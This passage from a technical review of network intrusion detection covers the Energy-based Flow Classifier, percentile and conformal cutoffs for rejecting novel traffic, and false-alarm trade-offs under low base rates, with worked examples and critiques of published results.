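$$h_i(a) = \ln\frac{f_i(a)}{f_i(Q)} - \sum_{j \ne i}\sum_b e_{ij}(a,b) f_j(b).$$

For every feature, the last value, $Q$, is the reference point for the other values, and its local field and couplings are zero.

To illustrate the formulas with an invented example, suppose flows have only two features, packet count (few or many) and duration (short or long), with "many" and "long" as the reference values. Of 1,000 benign training flows, 450 have few packets and a short duration, 450 have many packets and a long duration, and the other two combinations occur 50 times each.

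With a pseudocount weight of 0.5, each single value has a frequency of 0.5. Each of the two common pairs has a frequency of 0.35, and each of the two rare pairs has a frequency of 0.15. The covariance of "few" and "short" is $0.35 - 0.25 = 0.10$, and each feature has a variance of 0.25. The coupling is therefore $0.10/(0.25^2 - 0.10^2) = 1.90$, and both local fields are $-0.95$.

| Packets | Duration | Training flows | Energy |
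|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Short | 450 | 0 |
| Many | Long | 450 | 0 |
| Few | Long | 50 | 0.95 |
| Many | Short | 50 | 0.95 |

A burst of many packets in a short time gets a higher energy because that combination is unusual in benign traffic, even though many packets and short durations are each common there.

Because the energy is a sum, an analyst can also see which pairs of features raised it. Pontes and colleagues did this for the attacks in CIDDS-001. Denial-of-service attacks stood out mainly for their combination of packet count and duration. Port scans had unusual combinations of source and destination ports, but their packet counts and durations looked very normal.

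Classifying a flow takes little computation. With 80 features there are 3,160 pairs, so 13 classes require about 42,000 table lookups and additions per flow. Training takes more, because each class needs the inverse of a matrix with $80 \times 29 = 2{,}320$ rows when there are 30 bins. Adding bins quickly increases the computation and memory required. Luz's multi-class experiments on CICDDoS2019 ran out of memory at 90 and 100 bins on a machine with 13 GB.

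### The one-class version

The one-class version compares a flow's energy under the benign model with a single cutoff. Pontes and colleagues set the cutoff at the 95th percentile of the energies of the benign training flows, so no attack data influenced it. They intended the system to send flagged flows to have their packet contents inspected.

They drew ten random samples from each dataset, each with 10,000 benign and 10,000 malicious flows. They trained the classifier on 80% of each sample and tested it on the rest, then tested the same models on traffic from another source. The table gives the F1 score followed by the AUC, which does not depend on a cutoff and is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign flow.

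| Training traffic | Test traffic | Energy-based classifier | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDDS-001, simulated | Same source | 0.975 / 0.997 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.999 / 1.000 |
| CIDDS-001, simulated | CIDDS-001, real server | 0.675 / 0.720 | 0.556 / 0.619 | 0.269 / 0.714 |
| CICIDS2017 | Same source | 0.898 / 0.975 | 0.994 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 1.000 |
| CICIDS2017 | CICDDoS2019 | 0.787 / 0.781 | 0.168 / 0.525 | 0.021 / 0.867 |
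| CICDDoS2019 | Same source | 0.916 / 0.981 | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.997 / 1.000 |
| CICDDoS2019 | CICIDS2017 | 0.641 / 0.664 | 0.259 / 0.476 | 0.089 / 0.623 |

The tree-based classifiers, which were also trained on attacks, did better on familiar traffic, but the energy-based classifier had higher F1 scores than either of them on traffic from another source. Pontes and colleagues think the energy-based classifier probably avoided overfitting to particular attacks because it was trained only on benign flows.

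Part of that advantage comes from where the cutoff is placed. When trained on CICIDS2017 and tested on CICDDoS2019, the random forest ranked attacks above benign flows more reliably than the energy-based classifier did, with an AUC of 0.867 against 0.781. But its F1 score was only 0.021, because its default cutoff was badly placed for the new traffic. A better cutoff could have closed much of the gap in F1.

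The test on the real server is weak evidence about attacks because nobody had checked which of the server's flows were malicious. The dataset labels flows to the two web ports "unknown" and flows to all other ports "suspicious", and the experiment used these labels in place of benign and malicious. Destination port was also one of the classifier's features. The test therefore measured how well each classifier separated web traffic from other traffic.

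### Lowest energy first, then the cutoff

The multi-class version trains one model per class, including one for each known attack type. Each class $\ell$ has its own energy function $H_\ell$ and its own cutoff $t_\ell$, the 95th percentile of the energies that its training flows have under its own model. To label a flow, the classifier calculates its energy under every model and finds the class $r$ with the lowest. It then applies only that class's cutoff:

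$$m(x) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } H_r(x) \le t_r \\ \text{suspicious} & \text{if } H_r(x) > t_r \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } r = \arg\min_\ell H_\ell(x)$$

Suppose there are three known classes, with cutoffs of −40 for benign traffic, −55 for denial-of-service (DoS) attacks and −30 for port scans. Three invented flows then get these labels:

| Flow | Benign energy | DoS energy | Port-scan energy | Lowest | Cutoff for that class | Label |
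|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −48 | −20 | −12 | Benign | −40 | Benign |
| B | −35 | −30 | −10 | Benign | −40 | Suspicious |
| C | −42 | −50 | −8 | DoS | −55 | Suspicious |

Flow A is closest to benign traffic and well within the benign cutoff. Flow B is also closest to benign traffic, but its energy is 5 above the cutoff. Flow C has a benign energy of −42, which would pass the benign cutoff of −40, but its DoS energy is lower. The classifier therefore checks it against the DoS cutoff instead and rejects it as an unusual DoS attack.

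The one-class version would have labelled flow C benign. The multi-class rule flags it, which is correct if the flow is a novel attack related to known DoS attacks but a false alarm if it is an ordinary busy connection.

Rejection is optional in *Energy-based Flow Classifier*, the method's software package. Turning off the unknown label makes the multi-class version a closed-set classifier.

### Why the lowest energy may not mean the most probable class

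Pontes and colleagues leave out $Z$ because they need only energies, not probabilities. Computing $Z$ exactly would require summing a term for every possible flow, and 80 features with 30 bins each give about $10^{118}$ possible flows.

Leaving out $Z$ does no harm with a single class. It is the same for every flow, so it doesn't affect their order or which of them lie above the percentile cutoff. But each model in the multi-class version has its own constant, $Z_\ell$. Taking the logarithm of the probability gives

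$$\ln P_\ell(x) = -H_\ell(x) - \ln Z_\ell.$$

A class can have the lowest energy but a large $Z_\ell$, and therefore assign the flow a lower probability than another class does.

This can happen even with two features. In another invented example, 90% of port scans have few packets and 90% are short. Among benign flows, 50% have few packets and 10% are short. To keep the arithmetic simple, the two features are independent within each class, which makes the couplings zero, and there are no pseudocounts. "Many" and "long" are again the reference values. A new flow has few packets and a long duration:

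| Class | Energy | $Z$ | Probability of such a flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan | −2.20 | 100 | 9% |
| Benign | 0 | 2.22 | 45% |

The flow is five times as probable under the benign model, but its energy is lower under the port-scan model, so the classifier would choose the port-scan class.

The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of reference values. If these were "few" and "short" instead, the same flow would have an energy of 2.20 under the port-scan model and −2.20 under the benign model. The classifier would then choose benign, although the frequencies and probabilities are the same. Pontes and colleagues note that any value can be the reference as long as the choice is consistent, which is true when comparing flows under one model. In the multi-class version, however, the choice can change the label.

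Flow C could be a case of this. Its DoS energy is 8 lower than its benign energy, so the benign model would give it a higher probability than the DoS model would if $Z$ for DoS were more than about 3,000 times $Z$ for benign traffic. In the example with only two features, one $Z$ was already 45 times the other. Finding a flow's most probable class would also require knowing each class's share of the traffic.

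One possible repair is to compare the margins $H_\ell(x) - t_\ell$ instead of the energies. Adding $\ln Z_\ell$ to a class's energies would raise its cutoff by the same amount, so the constant cancels. Flow C has margins of −2 for benign, 5 for DoS and 22 for port scans, so this rule would label it benign.

The margin rule has drawbacks too. It rejects a flow only if every class would reject it, so it would send fewer flows to the suspicious class and might miss more novel attacks. It also may not choose the most probable class, because each class's cutoff depends on how widely its energies are spread.

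### Results when every attack type is known

Souza and colleagues tested the multi-class version on CICIDS2017, which contains about 2.8 million flows. About 80% are benign, and the rest belong to 12 attack types after the researchers merged three kinds of web attack into one. They split the data into five parts, testing on each in turn and training on the other four. They limited each class to 5,000 training flows but left the test data in its original proportions.

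| F1 score | Energy-based classifier | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Macro average (all classes count equally) | 0.752 | 0.731 |
| Weighted average (classes count by size) | 0.940 | 0.991 |
| Benign traffic | 0.949 | 0.994 |
| DoS Hulk (a web-server flood) | 0.823 | 0.991 |
| DoS slowloris (holds connections open) | 0.963 | 0.786 |
| SSH password guessing | 0.701 | 0.961 |
| Port scan | 0.969 | 0.987 |

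These figures come from the 2021 version of the paper. Luz cites the 2025 journal version for the same two macro averages and the same finding that the energy-based classifier was best in eight of the 13 classes.

The macro average of 0.752 does not match the individual class scores, which average 0.810. Dividing their sum by 14 instead of 13 gives 0.752. The calculation probably included the suspicious class, which had to score zero because no flow in this test truly belonged to it. The other classifiers had no such class, and their macro averages match the mean of their 13 scores.

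However, the energy-based classifier's lead over the decision tree depends on two tiny classes. The dataset has only 36 Infiltration flows and 11 Heartbleed flows (attacks that use a known software flaw to read a server's memory), so each test part contained about seven Infiltration flows and two Heartbleed flows. The energy-based classifier scored 0.347 on Infiltration and 0.800 on Heartbleed, while the decision tree scored 0.018 and 0.055. Over the other 11 classes, the two were nearly tied, with the decision tree averaging 0.858 and the energy-based classifier 0.853.

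The larger difference is in false alarms. The classifier labels a flow benign only if its energy is at or below the benign cutoff. About 5% of benign flows should fail that test if they resemble the training data, and the classifier also mislabels any that pass but have a lower energy under an attack model. An F1 score of 0.949 means the classifier gave at most 9.7% of benign flows another label. The limit for the decision tree is 1.2%.

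With a 95th-percentile cutoff, a classifier that rejected 5% of benign flows and made no other mistakes would therefore have a benign F1 score of 0.974. That shortfall of 0.026 from a perfect score accounts for nearly half of the gap between the two classifiers on benign traffic.

False alarms also affected the smaller attack classes. According to Souza and colleagues, the energy-based classifier found around 90% of botnet, Infiltration and web-attack flows. Together with the F1 scores, this implies that only about 43% of the flows labelled "botnet" were botnet traffic, with equivalent figures of 42% for web attacks and 21% for Infiltration. The researchers attribute the low precision to class imbalance: benign flows are so numerous that mislabelling a small share of them can produce more false alarms than there are real flows of a rare attack type. That explanation is reasonable, but real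 traffic is imbalanced too, so an analyst would still receive the wrong labels.

### Results when one attack type is left out

Souza and colleagues tested the energy-based classifier and the closed-set classifiers on novel attacks, again by leaving one attack type at a time out of training. The energy-based classifier labelled most flows from the missing type as suspicious for nine of the 12 attack types. It labelled around 80% of flows as suspicious for two slow denial-of-service attacks, slowloris and Slowhttptest.

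It missed almost all botnet flows, port scans and web attacks when those types were absent from training. Port scans are the second-largest attack class in the dataset, and the three missed types make up 29% of all attack flows. Counting by attack type, with nine successes out of 12, therefore makes the result look better than counting by flow.

Souza and colleagues suggest that these attacks take place in the application layer, where programs exchange content, and that identifying them requires inspecting packets. Their closed-set results suggest a different cause. When the training data included these attacks, the classifier used the same features to score 0.969 on port scans and find about 90% of botnet and web-attack flows. The features therefore contained enough information to recognise the attacks once the classifier had examples of them.

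More likely, the benign model gave these flows energies too low to exceed its cutoff. A novel attack counts as a miss when its energy is lowest under the benign model and within the benign cutoff. Port scans are a plausible example because in CIDDS-001 they had very normal packet counts and durations and stood out mainly in their port combinations. CICIDS2017 has about 80 features, so a few unusual pairs may make little difference to a sum over some 3,000 pairs.

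Souza and colleagues also compared the classifier with three other open-set methods (Baseline, ODIN and OCN) and found it broadly similar to the state of the art. That comparison used measures that do not depend on a cutoff. Their other two experiments kept each class's cutoff fixed after training. Luz later found that the best percentile depended on whether the task was two-class or multi-class, and both Pontes and colleagues and Souza and colleagues list a dynamic threshold as future work. Moving the cutoff could help with flows that are just inside it. But a benign cutoff low enough to catch attacks whose energies are typical of benign traffic would also reject much of the benign traffic.

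## Setting the cutoff from a percentile of scores

The Energy-based Flow Classifier rejects a flow when its energy is above the 95th percentile of the training energies for its closest class. Percentile cutoffs, which many other detectors also use, need no examples of novel attacks and let the operator choose what share of familiar traffic to reject. Whether the detector rejects that share depends on where the reference scores came from, how many there are and how closely new traffic resembles them.

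### From scores to a cutoff

The operator gathers reference flows from the known classes, scores them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The cutoff is the score with a chosen share $p$ of the reference scores at or below it.

In the invented example with benign traffic, port scans and floods, the operator scores 1,000 benign reference flows by their distance from the benign centre. The 950th lowest score is 3.2, so $p = 0.95$ gives a cutoff of 3.2. The 990th lowest is 4.0, so $p = 0.99$ gives the cutoff of 4 used in the earlier examples. If new benign flows come from the same distribution, about 5% of them will score above 3.2 and about 1% above 4.0. The rejection rate on familiar traffic is therefore about $1-p$, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

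The percentile does not determine how many novel attacks the detector will catch, because the reference scores used to set the cutoff are the same whatever the attack looks like. The stolen database scores 5.4, so both cutoffs reject it. If the thief copied the data in small pieces that looked like page loads, each flow might score 1.4, and both cutoffs would accept it.

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) likewise note in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that a limit on false alarms can hold for any scoring model, but the number of anomalies caught depends on how good the model is. The limit would hold even if the score were a random number, but a 95th-percentile cutoff would then reject 5% of benign flows and only 5% of novel attacks.

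Hassen and Chan (2018), in *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition*, justify the percentile differently, by assuming that a certain share of the training data, such as 1%, is noise. They then place the cutoff at the matching percentile, here the 99th. If the training data is clean, the rule still rejects about 1% of good inputs.

*Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) sets its cutoff at the most extreme training score, adjusted by a slack term. Without slack, this is a 100th-percentile cutoff, which accepts every training example, but a single odd or mislabelled example can set the cutoff for all future inputs.

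### Why the actual rejection rate differs

**Training scores are usually lower than fresh scores.** A model usually fits its training data better than fresh data. Suppose a class centre is the average of 10 training flows with a single feature. Each of those flows pulls the centre toward itself, so its expected squared distance from the centre is 0.9 times the class variance, compared with 1.1 times for a fresh flow. A cutoff set at a percentile of the training scores is therefore too low, and the detector rejects more fresh traffic than intended.

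The gap can be larger in flexible models. With 80 features and 30 bins, the Energy-based Flow Classifier estimates about 2.7 million couplings per class. Souza and colleagues trained each class on at most 5,000 flows and set the cutoff from those same flows. Pseudocounts limit overfitting, but the classifier probably still rejects more than 5% of fresh benign flows.

The usual remedy is a separate calibration set. Hennhöfer and colleagues require the same fixed scoring rule for the calibration flows and the new ones. An operator can also calibrate a detector already in use, as long as the calibration flows were not used to train it. If data is scarce, cross-validation can divide it into, say, ten parts and score each part with a model trained on the other nine. This uses the data more efficiently, but the guarantee is only approximate.

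*FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster version of cross-validation for an intrusion detector that protects devices such as smart-home equipment. The method trains one model on all the data, splits the same data into parts, scores each part with that model and pools the scores for each class. Because the parts together make up the training set, the resulting cutoff is an ordinary percentile of training scores, and splitting the data has no effect on it.

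This shortcut reduced the running time by nearly two thirds when training on CICIDS2018. Its F1 scores stayed within 0.003 of those from full cross-validation on all three training datasets. However, Barrett and colleagues do not report what share of new flows of familiar kinds each version rejected, which is the result that low training scores would affect.

**Some reference flows have the wrong label.** Suppose 200 of 10,000 supposedly benign flows are unnoticed attacks, all with higher scores than any benign flow. A 95th-percentile cutoff leaves those 200 attacks and 300 benign flows above it, so the detector will reject only about 3.1% of benign traffic rather than the intended 5%. With 600 unnoticed attacks, the cutoff would fall among the attack scores, and the detector would reject almost no benign flows and accept about a sixth of such attacks.

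Attacks in the training data can also change the model itself. When Lian and Guerra-Manzanares added attacks to their benign filter's training data, the filter flagged more normal traffic, although this arithmetic alone would predict less.

Flows are correlated. One backup job can produce hundreds of nearly identical flows. If 10,000 calibration flows came in groups of 100 with the same score, the cutoff would be only as precise as one set from 100 independent flows. A random split would also put near-copies of training flows in the calibration set, where their scores would be too low. Splitting by time or by machine reduces this problem.

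**A flow may be tested against another class's cutoff.** Suppose 50 of 1,000 port scans score above the port-scan cutoff. If 30 of them are closer to benign traffic and pass the benign cutoff, the classifier labels them benign and only the other 20 suspicious. Suppose another 20 scans would have passed the port-scan cutoff but are closer to floods and fail the flood cutoff. The classifier labels these suspicious too, for a total of 40, or 4% of the scans instead of 5%.

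One solution is to reject a flow only if it exceeds the cutoff of every class. The detector then rejects at most about 5% of port scans, because a rejected port scan must have exceeded the port-scan cutoff. The same limit holds for every other known class. This rule is equivalent to the margin rule suggested for the Energy-based Flow Classifier, and it also misses more novel attacks.

Barrett and colleagues' detector has a related mismatch. During calibration, a flow's score is 1 minus the probability of its true class, but in use it is 1 minus the probability of the predicted class. With two classes, the predicted class has a probability of at least 0.5, so the score in use never exceeds 0.5. If the cutoff is at the 95th percentile and the model misclassifies more than 5% of a class's calibration flows, that class's cutoff will be 0.5 or higher, and the detector can never reject a flow it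 assigns to that class.

### The conformal rank rule

Setting the cutoff at an ordinary percentile of the calibration scores gives a slightly wrong rejection rate, even when the calibration set is clean and separate. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach error guarantees to a model's output, corrects this by choosing the cutoff by rank.

Suppose there are $n$ calibration scores and one new score from the same source, with no ties. If every ordering is equally likely, the new score has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of taking each rank. The probability that it is higher than the $k$-th lowest calibration score is therefore

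$$\frac{n+1-k}{n+1}.$$

For a target rejection rate of $a = 1-p$, this must be no greater than $a$. The lowest rank that meets the condition is

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 calibration scores and a 5% target, $101 \times 0.95 = 95.95$, so the cutoff is the 96th lowest score. On average, this cutoff rejects $5/101$, or 4.95%, of similar flows. The 95th lowest score would reject 5.94%.

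The same rule can give each flow a p-value:

$$v(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high as } s(x)}{n+1}.$$

The detector rejects the flow if $v(x) \le a$. If three of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the flow's, its p-value is $4/100$, or 4%. A detector with a 5% target rejects the flow, while one with a 1% target does not. The p-value gives only the flow's position among the calibration scores, not the probability that the flow is benign.

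A p-value cannot be lower than $1/(n+1)$, so a 5% target requires at least 19 calibration examples. With exactly 19, the cutoff is the highest score. With 18, the cutoff would be the 19th lowest score, which does not exist, so the only way to guarantee the target is never to reject.

CICIDS2017 has 11 Heartbleed flows. Even if the operator used all of them for calibration, leaving none for training, the lowest possible p-value would be 8.3%. The dataset's 36 Infiltration flows are enough in total, but setting aside half of them for calibration would give the operator 18, one fewer than needed.

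Lower false-alarm targets need more data. A 1% target needs 99 examples, and a 0.1% target needs 999. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a target of 0.1% for an anomaly detector. With data sampled every 10 seconds, this gives about one false alarm every three hours.

Conformal prediction can also separate the two reasons to reject an input. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, calculate a p-value for each of two possible labels and keep every label whose p-value is above the target. The input is unfamiliar if no label remains and ambiguous if both do. The classifier outputs a label only when exactly one remains.

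### How much one calibration set can be off

The rank rule guarantees the target only on average over many possible calibration sets. An operator usually has just one, which may by chance contain too few high scores or too many. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the exact distribution of the share $C$ of similar flows that the resulting cutoff accepts:

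$$C \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n-k+1)$$

The rejection rate is $1-C$. Its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{a(1-a)/(n+2)}$, from the variance in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). To halve the spread, the operator needs about four times as many calibration flows. For a target of 5%, the formulas give:

| Calibration flows | Rank of the cutoff | Standard deviation of the rejection rate | Rejection rate for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
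|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 4.8 points | 0.3% to 14.6% |
| 100 | 96 | 2.1 points | 2.0% to 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 951 | 0.7 points | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 5,000 | 4,751 | 0.3 points | 4.5% to 5.5% |

Nineteen examples are therefore enough to define a 5% cutoff but far too few to make it reliable, because about one in seven calibration sets of that size would give a rejection rate above 10%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes.

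An operator who needs more certainty can choose a higher rank. With 100 calibration flows, taking the 99th lowest score instead of the 96th leaves a 4% chance that the true rejection rate exceeds 5%. The average rate falls to 2%, so the detector will miss more attacks. With 1,000 flows, taking the 960th lowest score gives an average rate of 4.1% and a less than 10% chance that the true rate exceeds 5%.

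This adjustment covers one cutoff chosen in advance. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives a stronger correction that holds for every cutoff at once, which matters when later steps use the p-values themselves. Hennhöfer and colleagues include such corrections in their software and report that these also reduce the number of anomalies found.

*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that a test adds its own sampling error. If an operator calibrates the cutoff on 100 flows and tests it on another 200, the measured rejection rate has a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, so a measured rate of 8% would not show a fault in the procedure.

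### When traffic no longer matches the calibration set

The rank rule and the table assume that the calibration flows and the new flow are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. Drift breaks it, and an attacker who changes the traffic can break it too.

In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, Li (2026) measured the effect of such changes on language models fine-tuned to classify flows. Each model receives a flow's features as text and scores five possible labels. The detector returns every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff, and this set is meant to include the true label 95% of the time. Li used 300 calibration flows and 300 test flows in each run, and randomly altered features that an attacker can control, such as the number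 of packets sent.

The table shows how often the true label was still in the set for one model, LLaMA3-8B, at the smaller of two levels of alteration. The reweighting method gives more weight to calibration flows that resemble the altered traffic.

| Dataset | Calibration on clean traffic | Clean traffic with reweighting | Calibration on similarly altered traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
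| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% |

Calibrating on altered traffic restored the guarantee, but the detector often returned too many labels to be useful. On CIC-IDS-2018, it returned an average of 4.2 of the five labels. A new cutoff doesn't change how the model ranks the labels, so it can't fix a model that no longer ranks the right one near the top.

The repair also depends on knowing how the attacker will alter the traffic. When Li simulated an attacker who repeatedly queried the model and kept the most damaging change, the true label was in the set only 87% to 88% of the time for LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018, and 76% to 79% for Qwen3-8B.

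Li's strongest defence was to remove every feature that the attacker could change directly or indirectly. On RT-IoT2022, no attack then affected the model's input, but accuracy on unaltered traffic fell by 7 to 14 percentage points.

These percentages differ from the rejection rate because, when the true label drops out of the set, the detector may return one wrong label, several or none. Li sends every result other than a single label to an analyst, so a single wrong label would pass without review. The experiments used only known attack types, so they show how altered traffic weakens a cutoff, but not how well the cutoff catches novel attacks. Barrett and colleagues likewise leave unseen attack families to future work.

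### One cutoff or one per class

A global cutoff uses a single percentile of all the reference scores, which fixes the overall rejection rate but not the rate for each class. Suppose a calibration set contains 9,500 benign flows and 500 port scans, and the cutoff is at the 95th percentile. The detector rejects the 500 flows above the cutoff, so its overall rejection rate is 5%. Those flows could all be benign, which would be 5.3% of the benign traffic, or they could be every port scan in the set.

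Li found a similar imbalance in the prediction sets. With one cutoff for all labels, the sets contained the true label close to 95% of the time overall, but as little as 48% of the time for a rare class in HIKARI-2021 and 60% for one in CIC-IDS-2018. More calibration data did not fix this. Separate cutoffs raised the worst rates to 98% and 94%, but made the HIKARI-2021 sets larger.

Hassen and Chan, by contrast, found that a global cutoff was consistently more accurate than separate cutoffs for each class in experiments on two malware collections and a set of handwritten digits. This may be partly because they train a neural network to keep each class close to its own centre and the centres far apart. Unlike raw flow features, the resulting features may make the classes similar enough in spread to share a cutoff.

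Small classes may be another reason. Some families in their Android malware collection have only about 40 samples, which leaves around 30 for training. The 99th percentile of 30 scores is close to the highest score, so separate cutoffs for these families would depend on one or two samples each. Small classes cannot explain the result for the digits, which have thousands of examples per class.

A global cutoff also avoids the earlier problem of calculating scores one way to set the cutoff and another way to apply it. Hassen and Chan use the distance to the closest class centre as the score at both stages. Separate cutoffs are still safer when classes differ in spread and each has enough calibration data. An operator could let the smallest classes share a cutoff, but would lose the guarantee for each one.

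Xian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *UDFS*, adjust separate cutoffs according to how easily the classifier confuses each class with others. They divide the average distance within class $c$ by its average distance to other classes, which gives a confusion score $S_c$. The cutoff is then

$$t_c = t_c^{\text{base}} \left[1 - \beta \tanh(z_c)\right],$$

where $t_c^{\text{base}}$ is a percentile of the class's training distances, $z_c$ is the number of standard deviations by which $S_c$ differs from the average class, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the adjustment. If the base cutoff is 4 and $\beta$ is 0.2, a class one standard deviation more confusing than average gets a cutoff of 3.4. A class one standard deviation less confusing gets 4.6.

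A tighter cutoff makes unfamiliar traffic less likely to be accepted as a class that lies close to others. But the detector will reject more traffic from the confusing classes than the base percentile implies, and less from the others, so the percentile no longer determines the rejection rate.

The cutoffs that Xian and colleagues call adaptive and dynamic are static, like the others in this section. They adapt to the classes, but their values come entirely from the training data and no rule changes them during use.

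The evidence for the adjustment is also indirect. Xian and colleagues tested the whole system on website traffic, not attacks. Its F1 score was 0.856 with 20 known websites and about 10,000 unknown ones. With 10 known GitHub repositories and 90 unknown ones, the score was 0.549, with 93% recall but only 45% precision. Xian and colleagues do not report the percentile or the value of $\beta$, and they did not test the system without the adjustment. They got strong results on traffic from a later period, but those tests included only known classes, so they are not evidence that the cutoffs still work when traffic drifts.

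### Choosing the percentile by experiment

Luz tested the Energy-based Flow Classifier with ten values of $p$, from 0.90 to 0.99, and ten bin counts, from 10 to 100. The two-class tests used the one-class version, which learns from benign traffic alone. For the multi-class tests, Luz trained the classifier on benign traffic and every attack type in the test.

| Test | Best $p$ | Bins | F1 score |
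|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, two classes | 0.91 to 0.93 | 50 to 70 | 0.80 |
| CICDDoS2019, two classes | 0.90 to 0.94 | 30 | 0.89 |
| CICIDS2017, multi-class | 0.99 | 10 | 0.90 |
| CICDDoS2019, multi-class | 0.95 to 0.99 | 10 | 0.58 |

In the two-class tests, every attack was new to the model. A lower cutoff caught more attacks, which made up for some extra false alarms. Luz calculated AUC from the final labels, so it equals the average of the shares of attacks caught and benign flows accepted. The best AUC on CICIDS2017 was also 0.80. If the classifier accepted about 92% of benign flows, as the cutoff was meant to ensure, it caught only about 68% of attacks. The same calculation gives about 86% for CICDDoS2019, where the best AUC was 0.89.

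The multi-class tests contained no novel attacks, so "suspicious" was always the wrong answer. Raising $p$ does not change which class has the lowest energy. It only replaces some "suspicious" labels with that class, which either corrects an error or exchanges one error for another. Accuracy therefore cannot fall as $p$ rises, and the classifier would score at least as well on these tests if it rejected nothing as it would with any cutoff.

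F1 does not follow this rule exactly, because extra wrong labels can lower the precision of a class. Even so, the best result on CICIDS2017 came at 0.99, the highest value tested. Luz recommends values near 0.99 for multi-class use because they produce fewer "unknown" labels. That is reasonable when every attack type is known, but it does not justify such a high cutoff against novel attacks. To tune $p$ for novel attacks, an operator has to leave some attack types out of training and include them in the test.

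Luz's other limits affect the choice of percentile. The two-class samples contained 10,000 benign and 10,000 malicious flows before the split into training and test data, so false alarms lower these scores far less than they would on a network where attacks are rare. The multi-class samples had at most 5,000 flows per class and left out classes with fewer than 1,000, including Heartbleed and Infiltration. Luz used a single split and chose the best settings on the same test data that supplied the scores. Small differences between neighbouring values of $p$ may therefore be due to chance.

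The pseudocount weight mattered more than the percentile. A weight of 0.1 raised the best two-class F1 scores to 0.91 on CICIDS2017 and 0.95 on CICDDoS2019, higher than with any combination of percentile and bins.

Luz's tests across datasets kept the percentile at 0.95, so they do not show whether the best percentile for one network would suit another. In these tests, the cutoff's usefulness depended heavily on the score. After training on CICIDS2017 with a weight of 0.1, the cutoff fell between the scores of most benign and most malicious flows in CICDDoS2019. With a weight of 0.9, the energies of the two groups overlapped heavily and the AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

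## Weighing false alarms against missed attacks

A percentile cutoff lets an operator choose the false alarm rate, but the miss rate depends on how the attack happens to score. A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while flows from one novel attack have a mean of 2 and the same spread. Any flow above the cutoff $t$ raises an alarm, and the classifier labels every other flow benign. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, then

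$$\text{false alarm rate} = 1 - \Phi(t), \qquad \text{miss rate} = \Phi(t - 2).$$

The network carries 10 million benign flows and 100 attack flows a day.

| False alarm rate | Cutoff | Miss rate | False alarms a day | Attack flows caught a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 36% | 500,000 | 64 | 1 in 7,800 |
| 1% | 2.326 | 63% | 100,000 | 37 | 1 in 2,700 |
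| 0.1% | 3.090 | 86% | 10,000 | 14 | 1 in 730 |
| 0.01% | 3.719 | 96% | 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 230 |

Even at the strictest setting, more than 99% of the alarms are false. Yet the score is fairly good by the usual measure, with an AUC of 0.92.

Meiri and colleagues measured a similar trade-off with ODIN on their benign-or-malware task. At a rejection rate of 10%, ODIN rejected 31% of unknown flows and 3% of known ones. At 30%, it rejected 66% of unknown flows and 18% of known ones. Raising the rate to 50% added only 9 percentage points for unknown flows, but 23 points for known ones. Of 661 unknown flows that ODIN failed to reject, the classifier labelled 659 benign.

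Those figures imply that about a quarter of the test flows were unknown. On the example network, where attacks are 1 flow in 100,000, rejecting even 3% of benign flows would produce 300,000 false alarms a day.

### Why most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate $\pi$, the share of all flows that are attacks. If $d$ is the share of attack flows that raise an alarm and $f$ is the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

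$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, $f$ matters much more than $d$. With the 5% cutoff, a detector that caught all 100 attack flows instead of 64 would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1 in 7,800 to 1 in 5,000.

People tend to overlook this, and the error is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

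Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting 10 records. A detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70% of intrusions at that false alarm rate, the share falls only to 58%. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms are real at best. The anomaly detectors in Axelsson's review had false alarm rates at least ten times too high.

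In the two-distribution example, the cutoff would have to be about 6.6 for half of the alarms to be real. At that cutoff, the detector would catch about one attack flow every 12 years. An operator who wants to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, therefore needs a better score or a higher base rate.

### How many alarms a team can investigate

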